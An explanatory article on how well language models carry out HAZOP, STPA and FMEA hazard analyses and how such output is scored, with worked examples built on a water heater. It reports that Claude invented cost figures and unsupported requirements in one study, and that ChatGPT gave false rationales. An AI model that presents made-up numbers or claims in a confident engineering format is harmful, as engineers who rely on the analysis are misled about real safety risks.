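# How Well Language Models Perform HAZOP, STPA and FMEA

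## What do HAZOP, STPA and FMEA require an analyst to produce?

Hazard analysis is the part of safety engineering in which people work out how a system could cause harm, preferably while they can still change the design. Three of its standard methods are HAZOP (hazard and operability study), STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) and FMEA (failure mode and effects analysis). Engineers apply them to chemical plants, aircraft, cars and radiotherapy clinics. The analysis produces tables or formal statements, on which engineers base alarms, procedures and design changes. The work is slow and requires several specialists at once. Since 2023, researchers have been testing whether language models can produce the hazard analysis that an expert team would.

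How well a language model performs may differ from one column of the worksheet to the next. An analyst can fill in some cells from a word list, but others require the engineering drawings or an argument about physics or how people behave, though all the cells look alike in the finished worksheet. In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) gave ChatGPT a description of a domestic water heater with four elements: a controller, a heating element, a tank and a thermometer. The controller sends an "enable" signal to the heating element, which heats the water for as long as the signal lasts. The thermometer reports the water temperature to the controller, which is meant to hold it at a setpoint. Water enters at 5 to 60 °C and leaves at the same rate. The danger is water leaving the tank above 90 °C. The worksheet rows below use this heater to illustrate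 the difference between cells and are not results from that experiment.

### HAZOP

The British chemical company ICI developed HAZOP in the early 1960s. According to ASEMS Online's *HAZOP*, a guide from the UK Ministry of Defence, ICI had concluded that the quality of its plant reviews depended too heavily on who was on the team, and it wanted a formal procedure. The method spread through the chemical industry after the Flixborough disaster, which killed 28 people.

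A HAZOP team first cuts the system into nodes, each small enough that the team can state its design intent, meaning what the designer wants it to do. (The international standard, IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), has "part" for node.) The team lists the properties of the node, such as flow or temperature, and applies guidewords to each property. The standard's seven basic guidewords are no, more, less, as well as, part of, reverse and other than, and there are four more for timing and sequence: early, late, before and after. A guideword and a property together make a deviation, so "more" and "temperature" make "temperature too high". For each deviation that could really occur, the team records causes, consequences and existing safeguards, and adds a recommendation where the safeguards look thin. One row for the heater might read:

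| Node | Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Safeguard | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank and heating element | More temperature | Thermometer reads low, so the controller keeps the element on | Water above 90 °C reaches a tap and scalds someone | None in the description | Fit a separate thermal cut-out |

One deviation usually needs several rows. In the Ministry of Defence guide's example of a tanker refuelling a ship at sea, "no flow" has three causes: a closed valve before the pump, a closed valve after it, and a blocked line or filter. The consequences also differ. The pump runs dry if the valve before it is closed and overheats if the valve after it is closed.

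### STPA

STPA starts from the losses people consider unacceptable and works back towards the equipment. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the method into four steps.

The analyst first lists losses, such as injury or property damage, and then the hazards that can lead to them. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss if conditions around the system are bad enough. For the heater, with "L-1: injury to people" as the loss, the hazard is "H-1: water leaves the tank above 90 °C [L-1]". "Thermometer failure" is a possible cause of H-1, not a hazard, because it describes a single component. Leveson and Thomas warn that analysts who list causes as hazards easily overlook less obvious causes later.

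The analyst next draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what, with commands running down and feedback running up. The heater has a single loop, in which the controller sends the enable signal down and the thermometer sends the temperature back up. An airliner's diagram includes air traffic control, the crew and the automation.

The analyst then goes through every command in the diagram and looks for unsafe control actions. A command can lead to a hazard in four ways:

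- the controller does not give it;
- the controller gives it;
- the controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- the command stops too soon or lasts too long.

A complete unsafe control action has five parts: the controller, the type, the command, the context and a link to a hazard. An example for the heater is *the controller / keeps providing / the enable signal / after the water has reached its setpoint / [H-1]*. The context matters most because, without it, all heating would count as unsafe.

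Whether a control action is unsafe also depends on the list of losses. If the controller never sends the enable signal, the household gets cold showers, which are not a hazard on the list above. If the analyst adds illness from bacteria that grow in lukewarm tanks to the losses, the missing signal also becomes an unsafe control action.

The last step is to explain how each unsafe control action could happen. Suppose that every part is working, but cold water enters the tank right beside the thermometer. The thermometer correctly measures the cool water around it, so the controller keeps heating even though the water at the top of the tank is already far hotter. Leveson and Thomas give a similar example from aviation, in which wheel-speed signals briefly drop to zero during anti-skid braking, so the automatic brake controller treats the aircraft as stopped and does not brake. The analyst must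 also look for cases in which the controller acts correctly but the equipment does not carry out its command, such as when a stuck relay keeps the element hot after the enable signal has ended.

### FMEA

BSI's *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (2018), the British edition of the international standard, has the analyst start by dividing the product or process into elements. The analyst then states each element's function and lists its failure modes, the specific ways it can fail. For each failure mode, the analyst adds the existing controls, the local effect, the final effect on the whole system, and the causes.

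Ranking the failure modes is optional, but most of the FMEAs that researchers have set for language models include it, usually through the risk priority number. That number is the product of three ratings, each from 1 to 10: severity (S), occurrence (O) and detection (D). The detection scale runs against intuition, since a high rating means that the failure is hard to detect. For the heater:

| Component | Failure mode | Effects | Cause | S | O | D | Risk priority number |
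|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer | Reads low | Controller keeps the element on; water above 90 °C scalds someone | Sensor drifts with age | 8 | 3 | 5 | 8 × 3 × 5 = 120 |

The element can also be a step that a person carries out. *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026) studied software that plans radiotherapy. The highest-ranked row was "QA step bypassed", in which users skip their own quality checks because they assume the software has already done them. The study's experts rated it 8 for severity, 5 for occurrence and 9 for detection, which multiply to 360.

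These products are less exact than they look. Nair and colleagues used a threshold of 125, taken from an earlier study, to mark high-risk failure modes. The heater's 120 falls just below it, and one more point on severity, occurrence or detection would raise it to 135, 160 or 144. Equal products can also represent very different risks. Quality Digest (2020), a trade magazine, compares a failure mode rated 10, 8 and 3 with another rated 3, 8 and 10. Both come to 240, but one can kill a customer and the other causes a minor annoyance. According to VDA QMC's *AIAG and VDA-FMEA-Handbook* (2023), the car industry's current handbook has replaced the number for setting priorities with an "action priority" that gives severity the most weight. A study that compares a model's risk priority numbers with an expert's is therefore using a measure that part of the profession has abandoned.

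The low-reading thermometer appears in all three analyses: as a cause in the HAZOP row, a failure mode in the FMEA, and one possible explanation in STPA. Only STPA would naturally find the badly placed thermometer, because no component fails. Slides from INCOSE, the professional body for systems engineers, make the same distinction between unreliable and unsafe, using the example of a spacecraft whose software registered a landing and cut the descent engines 40 metres above the surface. Conversely, an FMEA of the heater would include a burnt-out heating element, which is a nuisance but not a hazard under H-1. Two competent analyses of the same heater can therefore contain different items, so an expert FMEA is a poor reference for grading a model's STPA.

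### Lists, design facts and judgement

| Method | Mostly enumeration | Facts about this design | Causal reasoning or judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAZOP | Pairing guidewords with properties | Nodes, design intent, safeguards | Which deviations are credible; causes and consequences; whether the safeguards suffice |
| STPA | Pairing each command with the four types | Control structure | Losses and hazards; the context that makes a command unsafe; causal scenarios |
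| FMEA | Going through the elements one by one | Functions, existing controls | Failure modes beyond the generic ones; final effects; ratings |

Listing deviations is nearly mechanical, so a long list is weak evidence that a model can analyse a plant. Seven guidewords and three properties of the tank (temperature, flow and level) give 21 combinations, which a spreadsheet could generate. Some combinations are meaningless. "Reverse flow" is water running back into the main, but "reverse temperature" describes nothing that could happen, and IEC expects the study leader to choose the applicable pairs beforehand. STPA's grid for the heater has only four cells, which pair one command with each of four types of unsafe control action. Leveson and Thomas call the four types provably complete, though a cell may hold several unsafe control actions or none.

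An analyst also needs facts about the specific design, which general knowledge cannot replace. The description of the heater doesn't specify where in the tank the thermometer sits, or whether the controller switches the element off or continues with the last reading when the thermometer signal disappears. It also includes no thermal cut-out. Many real water heaters have one, so a model trained on a lot of text about water heaters could easily write "thermal cut-out" in the safeguard column. For this heater, that entry would be false and dangerous, because a reader of the worksheet would assume the scalding risk was covered. IEC requires an accurate and complete representation of the design before a HAZOP starts.

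The analyst has to supply the causal reasoning that the grid leaves out. In the stuck relay example, cold water enters the tank and carries heat away while someone is running a tap. At night nobody draws water, so the element heats the same tankful for hours, and the first person to open a tap in the morning gets the overheated water. "More temperature" points towards this case, but the analyst has to identify the overnight conditions without a guideword for them. The scenario step of STPA is difficult for people too. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal procedure for it, partly because new practitioners may get stuck and partly because reviewers need a way to find gaps.

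Experts differ on which step is difficult. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) singles out the search for unsafe control actions as highly dependent on the analyst's expertise, although the grid for that search has only four columns. The two views are compatible if the grid is easy to fill in but the context that makes an action unsafe is hard to identify. HAZOP also depends on people, and ASEMS Online still lists reliance on the leader's skill and the team's knowledge among its drawbacks. A similar complaint led ICI to devise HAZOP.

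### What the model receives, and what its answer is up against

A language model works from a prompt, which is the text (and with some models the images) that the researcher supplies. In these studies the prompt nearly always contains a description of the system, in sentences or as a drawing, and instructions on which method to follow, which columns to fill in and sometimes how a hazard is defined. Some researchers add finished rows from another analysis as worked examples, so that the model can copy their form and level of detail. Others use retrieval, in which a search program finds passages in a collection of manuals, standards or old worksheets and adds them to the prompt. Researchers can also supply a document directly, as a member of Nair's team did with the user manual of the radiotherapy software.

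These additions help with different columns. Worked examples mainly teach the model the format. A manual or a retrieved passage can supply design facts if it describes the system being analysed and not a similar one. The model, or the person who reviews its answer, still has to judge whether a safeguard is sufficient.

The researchers used human expertise in different ways to assess the models' results. Qi and colleagues compared ChatGPT's results with published expert analyses of two systems, one of them automatic emergency braking in cars. Nair and colleagues excluded failure modes that earlier expert FMEAs of the same software had already found, because they wanted only new ones. Diemert and Weber, both experienced users of STPA, judged the answers themselves without comparing them to a finished analysis.

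Expert-made reference analyses can also contain mistakes. The braking analysis, as Qi and colleagues reproduce it, lists inadequate or missing sensor signals as hazards. It also lists the unsafe control action "Braking too long or too short causes a hazard" without giving any context. Both entries break the rules of the *STPA Handbook*, so a model that followed the handbook more strictly than these experts did would have matched their analysis less closely.

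## How is a model's hazard analysis scored against an expert's?

Scoring has to allow for a model being right when it disagrees with the experts, because a reference analysis can contain mistakes, as the one for emergency braking did. Researchers match the model's items against the reference analysis, ask experts to judge each item on its merits, or use a program to measure how similar the two texts are. These methods can give very different results for the same worksheet. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026), HAZOP worksheets from GPT-4o and three other models scored above 86% for similarity to an expert's, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid.

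### Matching items to a reference analysis

Take an expert who lists 20 hazards for a plant and a model that lists 30. A researcher compares the lists and pairs 12 of the model's items with 12 of the expert's. Two measures follow from these counts:

- Recall = matched items ÷ items in the reference analysis = 12 ÷ 20 = 0.60
- Precision by matching = matched items ÷ all the model's items = 12 ÷ 30 = 0.40

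Recall alone is easy to inflate, because a model that lists every conceivable failure will match nearly everything the expert wrote. Precision falls when a model pads its list like this. Researchers often merge the two measures into F1, their harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower value:

- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 1.00 = 0.48

A model with a recall of 0.40 and a precision of 0.60 would also get 0.48, but a safety engineer would not consider the two models equally good. A surplus row takes a reviewer a few minutes to check, whereas people may not notice a missing row until someone gets hurt. F1 gives both errors the same weight, so when a study reports only F1, a safety engineer can't tell what share of the expert's rows the model missed, which is what they most need to know.

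That leaves 18 items that match nothing. Suppose that experts review them and sort them as follows:

| The model's 30 items | Number | Correct by matching? | Correct after review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a hazard on the expert's list | 12 | Yes | Yes |
| New valid hazards | 5 | No | Yes |
| Duplicates of the model's other items | 4 | No | No |
| Rejected | 9 | No | No |

Precision after review is (12 + 5) ÷ 30, or 0.57. If the researcher deletes the duplicates before counting, it becomes 17 ÷ 26, or 0.65. Both figures are defensible but not comparable, so a study needs to state which one it gives.

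Matching alone treats all 18 unmatched items as equally wrong. An expert could easily overlook the water heater's relay sticking overnight, so a model that lists it has found a real hazard missing from the reference analysis. Listing "thermal cut-out fails to trip" lowers precision by the same amount, although that hazard is invented, because the description of this heater includes no thermal cut-out. In the plant example, 14 of the unmatched items are not duplicates. Matching gives a precision of 0.40 however many of those 14 are real hazards, but the true precision would be 0.40 if none were and 26 ÷ 30, or 0.87, if all were.

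Researchers can partly correct for this by pooling the two lists. The expert's 20 hazards and the model's 5 new ones make a pool of 25, so the expert scores 20 ÷ 25 = 0.80 and the model 17 ÷ 25 = 0.68. The expert no longer gets a perfect score by definition, but the comparison still favours the expert because the reviewers checked the model's unmatched items and accepted the expert's without review. They might have rejected some of the expert's 20 if they had checked those too. Pooled scores also depend on who contributed to the pool. If a third analyst added five more hazards, the expert would drop to 0.67 and the model to 0.57, although neither of their lists had changed.

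### What counts as a match

All of these figures depend on the number 12, and that number depends on how the researcher decides that two items are the same.

The strictest rule is to look for the same words. A common measure, the Jaccard similarity, divides the number of words two items share by the number of distinct words in the two combined. "Thermometer reads low" and "temperature sensor under-reports" describe the same fault but share no words, so they score 0. "Thermometer reads low" and "thermometer reads high" share two of four words and score 0.5, although the first fault scalds someone and the second leaves the household with cold water. A program that matches items scoring at least 0.4 would pair these opposite faults and miss the paraphrase.

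*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) used that threshold to compare STPA results from different models. The match rate was 43 to 61 percentage points lower than when the results were compared by meaning. Programs that compare words usually discard very common ones first. The standard lists of such words often include "no", "not", "before" and "after", all of which can reverse or shift the meaning of a hazard. "No", "before" and "after" are also HAZOP guidewords.

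Comparing items by meaning relies on embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a program computes from texts so that texts about similar things get similar lists. Closeness is usually measured by cosine similarity, which multiplies two lists number by number, adds up the products and divides by the product of the lists' lengths as vectors. Identical texts score 1. The researcher picks a threshold and counts any pair above it as a match, usually allowing each item only one partner. *Structured Document Generation for Industrial Equipment* (Lynch, Lorenzi and colleagues, 2025) matches the components in an FMEA this way. This method can match paraphrases, but the scores depend on the threshold. For the same model worksheet in the plant example, a strict threshold might leave 8 matches, giving a recall of 0.40 and a precision of 0.27, while a lenient one might produce 16, giving 0.80 and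 0.53.

Embeddings also handle opposites badly. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences that differ only in "may be" and "may very well be". Their similarity is 0.96, and negating one of them raises it to 0.98. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) traces the problem to training. Embedding programs learn a word from the words around it, and opposites such as "open" and "closed" appear in the same surroundings. Developers still use embedding similarity to grade language models' answers, as *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) points out.

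This weakness is serious in hazard analysis because two of STPA's four types of unsafe control action differ only in whether the controller gives the command. "The controller sends the enable signal when the water is above its setpoint" and "the controller does not send the enable signal when the water is above its setpoint" use nearly the same words, but only the first is dangerous. The descriptions of the two closed valves in the Ministry of Defence's refuelling example, one before the pump and one after it, differ by a single word. A program could easily match one valve to the other and credit the model with a hazard it had missed.

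A human matcher can see such differences but has to decide how finely to divide the hazards. Suppose the expert wrote "thermometer fault" and the model wrote three rows, for a low reading, a high reading and a lost signal. The model gets three matches if several rows can match the same item, but only one if each item can be matched once. The matcher might also decide that "thermometer fault" is too vague to match anything. Short names raise fewer of these problems. *From Documents to Database* (2025), for instance, scores failure locations, which are just machine parts, in FMEAs of 12 types of equipment. High scores on part names are not evidence that a model can explain how the parts fail.

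### Expert judgement of each item

Experts can also judge the model's items without a reference analysis, as Diemert and Weber did for the water heater. This lets them separate valid hazards that a reference analysis would miss from ones the model invented, which matching cannot do. But they don't see the hazards the model missed, so this method measures precision and not recall. The reviewers also need the design documents, because someone who only knows water heaters in general might well accept the invented thermal cut-out.

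Reviewers disagree, and some of their agreement is luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for the luck:

- Kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two reviewers judge the 14 unmatched items that are not duplicates. One accepts 5 and the other accepts 6. They both accept 4 of the same items and both reject 7, so they agree on 11 of 14, or 0.786. If each had accepted as many items as before, but at random, they would agree on average on (5/14 × 6/14) + (9/14 × 8/14) = 0.520 of them. Kappa is therefore (0.786 − 0.520) ÷ (1 − 0.520), or about 0.55. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Two engineers with the same training can share a blind spot, so even a high kappa does not prove that the reviewers are right.

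Some researchers use another language model as the judge, which takes little effort but adds a second source of error. Tetteh and colleagues used one only as a cross-check, and its agreement with their keyword scanner had a kappa of 0.39.

Ratings from 1 to 10 need other measures. Correlation is common, but it ignores a constant shift. If a model rated severity, occurrence and detection two points higher than the expert for every failure mode, the correlation would be perfect. But the risk priority number for the heater's low-reading thermometer would rise from 8 × 3 × 5 = 120 to 10 × 5 × 7 = 350, far above Nair and colleagues' threshold of 125.

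Experts' ratings can also differ widely. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, staff at a British radiotherapy centre first rated 34 failure modes separately. For 17 of them, individual ratings of severity, occurrence or detection differed by more than 5 points. The team then agreed on scores in a meeting, where it also removed two failure modes and added four. A model scored against the final table is therefore being compared with a compromise that was far from many of the experts' initial ratings.

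### Automatic text similarity

The easiest way to score a worksheet is to compare its whole text with the expert's, without matching individual hazards. Older measures such as BLEU and ROUGE, which come from machine translation and summarisation, count shared words and word sequences, so synonyms don't count as matches. BERTScore compares the words of the two texts using embeddings. It also reports "precision", "recall" and "F1", but these measure how similar the words are, not what share of the hazards was found.

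The scale of such a score can also mislead. In the sample output on PyPI's *PyTorch implementation of BERT score*, the same texts get an F1 of 0.959 before an optional rescaling and 0.759 after it. The developers added the rescaling because good and bad examples get very similar raw scores, according to the release notes on PyUp. To interpret an F1 of 0.9, readers therefore need to know what the researchers counted.

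In *Trust at Your Own Peril*, Topcu, Husain and colleagues (2025) tested how reliable high similarity scores are by having people read the text that received them. The text came from systems engineering documents, not hazard analyses. Their reference was a US Defense Acquisition University teaching case about Bulldog, a fictional unmanned ground vehicle that finds and neutralises threats such as landmines. They divided the case documents into about 52 passages of a paragraph or two and wrote a prompt for each. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude then wrote their own versions from a description of the vehicle and its missions.

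The researchers scored the results with MAUVE, which compares the statistical distribution of a batch of machine text with that of a batch of human text. It runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the distributions are identical. They tried three versions of the prompts:

| Prompts | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| More detail on content | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |
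| Length limit added | 0.9137 | 0.9749 | 0.9932 |

Adding detail about the content to the prompt barely changed the scores, but an instruction such as "no more than four sentences" raised them from near zero to above 0.9. Shorter answers are unlikely to have improved the engineering that much. GPT-3.5 Turbo also scored higher than the more capable GPT-4.

The best-scoring set was Claude's answers to the prompts with a length limit. Two people then independently read it, and a third combined their findings. They found three kinds of fault.

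Claude often wrote firm requirements where the document called for a statement of needs. For a brief environmental attribute, the human experts had written that the vehicle must comply with environmental law, while Claude specified operation from −20 to +60 °C and in sandstorms, without any analysis to support the figures. Over half the answers to 35 similar prompts contained such requirements.

Claude also made up numbers. The experts put the cost of one vehicle at $0.60 million, while Claude's figure was $383 million. For the whole fleet over its lifetime, the experts' figure was $3,500 million and Claude's was $25 million, about a fifteenth of its own figure for a single vehicle.

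The remaining fault was setting requirements that were too ambitious. For protecting troops, the experts required a mine-detection probability above 0.95. Claude's requirement, which nobody could test, was that the vehicle limit losses from enemy attack, accidents, natural disasters and disease.

Claude's made-up costs are the most worrying for hazard analysis, because an FMEA also requires numbers. The costs had the right format, with a threshold, an objective and a fiscal year. A severity or occurrence rating can look just as proper without any evidence to support it. MAUVE could not have detected the made-up costs, because it compares whole batches of answers and does not check individual ones.

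The study used one set of reference documents, and newer models had replaced the three it tested by the time it appeared. The readers knew that a language model had written the text. They read only the top-scoring set, so the study cannot show whether lower-scoring sets were better or worse. But one set that scored 0.99 despite its absurd costs is enough to show that high similarity does not guarantee sound content.

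### Hazards that nobody listed

Recall and precision do not include hazards that both the expert and the model missed, so a model can have a recall of 1.0 even if it misses every hazard the expert missed.

Real reference analyses have serious gaps. In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) had two hospital teams in England each carry out an FMEA on the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin, and compared the results with 22 incidents that staff had reported over three years. Nine were of types that neither team had listed, and seven of these were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure. A consultant who reviewed the FMEAs also pointed out that the teams had not listed failures to check for allergies or to record the patient's weight and age. Twenty-two reports are a small sample, and staff do not report every error, but a model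 that reproduced both FMEAs perfectly would still have missed the omitted doses.

The overlap between two hazard lists allows a rough estimate of how many hazards both missed. The method, capture-recapture, comes from biology. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* explains that biologists catch some animals, mark and release them, and later count how many animals in a new catch are marked. Researchers have applied the method to software inspection since 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004). Each inspector's list of faults in a document counts as a catch, and the more the lists overlap, the fewer faults probably remain unfound.

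In the plant example, the expert "marked" 20 hazards. The model caught 17 real ones, the 12 matches and the 5 new hazards, and 12 of the 17 carried the expert's mark. If the expert found the same share of all hazards as of the model's 17, then:

- Estimated total = expert's hazards × model's valid hazards ÷ hazards on both lists = 20 × 17 ÷ 12 ≈ 28

The two lists together contain 25 hazards, so about three would be missing from both.

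That figure is probably too low. The formula assumes that the expert is no more likely to find a hazard the model found than one it missed. But both have learned from the same textbooks, standards and accident reports, so they will tend to find the same well-known hazards and miss the same unusual ones. This inflates the overlap and lowers the estimate.

Suppose the plant really has 45 hazards, 15 from the textbooks and 30 that arise from its particular layout. The expert finds 14 of the textbook hazards and the model 12, with 11 in common. Of the other 30, the expert finds 6 and the model 5, with 1 in common. The expert's total is again 20 and the model's 17, with 12 in common, so the formula again gives 28. That estimate implies that both lists miss the same three hazards, but they actually miss 20, all specific to this plant.

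Software researchers found the same problem. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, found that capture-recapture underestimates the remaining faults because inspections do not fully meet its assumptions. *A Comprehensive Evaluation* (2001) recommends a version that allows some faults to be harder to find than others, used with the jackknife estimator. With two lists, the simplest jackknife adds half of the hazards that appear on only one list. Here that is half of 13, which brings the total to about 32, still far below 45.

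Two lists are also very few. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for suitable estimates. Wohlin, Petersson and colleagues (2001), in *Defect content estimation for two reviewers*, warn that reliable estimates are difficult or even impossible with few reviewers. Adding three more language models would not solve this, because they are trained on much the same text.

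Missed matches raise the estimate instead. If a strict rule counts only 8 of the 12 real matches, and the reviewers accept the other 4 as new hazards, the formula gives 20 × 17 ÷ 8, or about 43. The estimate is best used as a warning that hazards remain, and a low figure is no reason to stop looking.

### The need for a second human team

A recall of 0.60 sounds mediocre, but it means little until someone measures how well another group of experts would do. The two hospital teams provide one such measurement. Westgard (2012), in *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?*, summarises an earlier paper by the same researchers that compared the teams' FMEAs:

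| | Team 1 | Team 2 | In common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure modes | About 50 | About 50 | 17 |
| Causes | 21 | 32 | 10 |
| Recommendations | 26 | 39 | 9 |
| Sum of risk priority numbers | 1,165 | 4,518 | – |

If one team's FMEA were the reference analysis, the other team's recall would be about 17 ÷ 50, or 0.34. The teams also disagreed on which five failure modes were most important. A model with a recall of 0.60 against either team's FMEA would have matched it more closely than the other team did.

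One pair of hospital teams cannot set a standard for the whole field. The teams divided the process differently, into 23 and 29 sub-processes, so some of the mismatch may come from differences in wording and level of detail. Engineers who start from the same finished control structure would probably agree more often. A researcher has to measure how much more often before calling a model's score good or bad.

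A fair test would give a second human team the same documents and instructions as the model, and score both against the first team with the same matching rule. Reviewers would then judge every unmatched item, including those from the human teams, without knowing who wrote it. The obstacle is staff time. According to figures Westgard quotes from the hospital researchers, a published healthcare FMEA took an average of eight 90-minute meetings with eight people, or 96 person-hours, and a second team would double that.

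## Can models find unsafe control actions when given the control structure?

Finding unsafe control actions is a convenient task for a language model because the control structure lists the commands to examine and STPA defines four ways each could be unsafe. The model still has to work out in which context a command becomes dangerous and which hazard follows. Researchers first tried this in 2023 with early versions of ChatGPT, and by 2025 experts were accepting most of the unsafe control actions that GPT-4o wrote. It is much less clear how many a model misses, because the only comparisons with expert lists are small, and in the one with the best results, experts rewrote the model's answers.

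### Seventy-eight questions about a water heater

Diemert and Weber used the ChatGPT release of 9 January 2023 on three versions of their water heater. In the simplest, the enable signal is the controller's only command. The more complex versions add valves that control the flow into and out of the tank, and a second feedback loop inside the plant, such as a heat exchanger. For each version, they described the control structure in short template sentences, one for every arrow in the diagram, and defined the hazard as water leaving the tank above 90 °C. They called this a "dangerous event" in the prompt because ChatGPT might have learned other meanings of "hazard".

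They then asked ChatGPT a yes-or-no question for each pairing of a control action with a guideword, for example whether sending the enable signal too early could push the outgoing water above 90 °C. The guidewords were "provided", "not provided", "too early", "too late", "stopped too soon" and "applied too long". They asked 6 questions about the simplest heater, 28 about the middle version and 44 about the most complex, and kept ChatGPT's first answer to each.

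ChatGPT always added a rationale, and its answers averaged about 120 words. Diemert and Weber each classified every word as correct and useful, correct but not useful, or incorrect. They counted text as useful if it helped an analyst decide whether the command could cause the hazard. ChatGPT often advised adding safety mechanisms, which is sensible but doesn't answer the question, so they classified that advice as correct but not useful.

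A single answer could contain all three. When asked whether opening the inflow valve too early could overheat the outgoing water, ChatGPT correctly said no. It then wrote that the valve does not affect the outgoing water's temperature, which is false because incoming water cools the tank. An engineer who believed this would probably overlook the dangerous case, in which the valve stays shut while the element keeps heating the same water.

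| | Simplest | Middle | Most complex | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 6 | 28 | 44 | 78 |
| Responses with some useful content | 5 (83%) | 20 (71%) | 25 (57%) | 50 (64%) |
| Responses with some incorrect content | 3 (50%) | 14 (50%) | 29 (66%) | 46 (59%) |
| Correct and useful words | 49% | 44% | 28% | 36% |
| Incorrect words | 11% | 17% | 36% | 27% |

(Diemert and Weber print 70% for the 29 of 44 responses with incorrect content, but the correct figure is 66%.)

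The 64% is generous because a response needed only one useful word to count, although every response that counted had at least 23 useful words. At least 18 of the 78 responses mixed useful and incorrect content, and only 32 (41%) contained nothing incorrect.

Word counts also don't show whether a response reached the right verdict. If a response opened with the wrong yes or no and followed it with five true sentences about water heaters, most of its words would still count as correct. Diemert and Weber do not report how many of the 78 verdicts were right, which an analyst filling in the STPA grid needs to know. They did notice that ChatGPT seemed to use "no" and "unlikely" interchangeably, which makes some verdicts hard to interpret.

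The experiment also tested less than its title suggests. Its 78 questions tested whether ChatGPT could trace the causes of a hazard that people had already identified, not whether it could discover hazards. The researchers ended the system description by stating that there were no other dangerous events. When they left that statement out in preliminary trials, ChatGPT brought up others, such as water freezing in the tank. The researchers also asked about every guideword themselves, so ChatGPT could not skip one.

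The two analysts had a high agreement, with a kappa of 0.89, but they measured it after discussing their codes and changing some of them. It therefore doesn't show whether two other analysts, working separately, would code the answers the same way. Hedging words caused a lot of the initial disagreement, such as "primarily" in ChatGPT's statement that the water temperature is primarily determined by the heater and the surrounding air.

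Diemert and Weber found that reading a wrong rationale could still help them, because it made them think harder about the system. But both were experienced with STPA, and someone new to the method might believe the rationale.

### Did the answers get worse as the heater got more complex?

The share of incorrect words rose from 11% to 17% to 36%, and Diemert and Weber report both increases as statistically significant. But their test treats every word as a separate observation, even though words in the same sentence are right or wrong together. When an analyst rejects a 30-word sentence, the test counts 30 independent errors, which makes the evidence look far stronger than it is.

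The averages they published allow a rough check that uses whole responses instead. A response contained 15.5 incorrect words on average for the simplest heater, 19.8 for the middle version and 41.5 for the most complex, with standard deviations of 19.7, 24.4 and 42.3. Dividing the difference between two averages by its standard error shows how far it stands out from chance, and anything below about 2 is weak evidence:

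- Simplest to middle: (19.8 − 15.5) ÷ √(19.7²/6 + 24.4²/28) ≈ 0.5
- Middle to most complex: (41.5 − 19.8) ÷ √(24.4²/28 + 42.3²/44) ≈ 2.8

The corresponding value for the first step in the word-level test was 4.2. When responses are the unit of analysis, the first increase could easily be chance. The second probably isn't, though its p-value of roughly 0.007 would be above the strict threshold of 0.00167 that Diemert and Weber set to allow for six comparisons.

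Even if the second increase is real, ChatGPT may have struggled with indirect causes rather than with complexity. All six questions about the simplest heater concern the enable signal, which acts directly on the temperature. Many of the later questions concern valves, which change the temperature only by changing how much cold water enters and how long it stays. ChatGPT might have done just as badly on a small system with an indirect cause.

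### Three ways of working with ChatGPT

Qi and colleagues studied how much the experts' involvement matters. Their first version, from 2023, describes ChatGPT as running on GPT-3.5, and Qi and colleagues published the journal version in 2025. They chose two systems with published expert analyses: automatic emergency braking, and electricity demand management, in which software adjusts how much power consumers draw so that the grid can cope. They tried three schemes:

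- One-shot: the researchers named the system and asked for an STPA, and ChatGPT did the rest.
- Step-by-step: they asked for each step of STPA in turn, without analysing the previous answer.
- Expert-revised: safety experts rewrote each answer before moving on to the next step.

According to Qi and colleagues, the one-shot scheme missed unsafe control actions on the expert lists, while both multi-step schemes produced supersets of them, meaning everything on the lists and more. The braking transcripts in their appendix give a less tidy picture. The expert list for the brake command has four items, one for each STPA type:

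| Expert item | One-shot | Step-by-step | Expert-revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| No brake command | Sensor fails to detect an obstacle | Missing | Braking failure, added by the experts |
| Braking without a collision risk | Missing | False braking | Braking for a wrongly identified object |
| Braking too late | Delay in decision-making | Delayed braking | Delayed braking |
| Braking too long or too short | Missing | Nearest: too much or too little force | Nearest: too much or too little force |

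The researchers matched the step-by-step scheme's results to only three of the four items, which contradicts the claim that those results were a superset. The scheme missed the most basic failure of an emergency brake, that the car doesn't brake.

The matching is also lenient. One expert item is about how long the brakes stay on, whereas the nearest ChatGPT items are about how hard they are applied. Under a stricter rule, the step-by-step scheme would have found two of four. The one-shot entries are barely unsafe control actions, since a sensor that fails to detect an obstacle is a cause of an unsafe control action.

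The expert-revised scheme did cover the whole list, but ChatGPT's draft for that scheme also left out the case where the brake command is not given. The experts added "braking failure" in revision. They also removed ChatGPT's item about brakes that stay engaged after the car has avoided the collision. That item was the draft's clearest example of a command that lasts too long, and it would have matched the expert item about duration better than the entry about force did.

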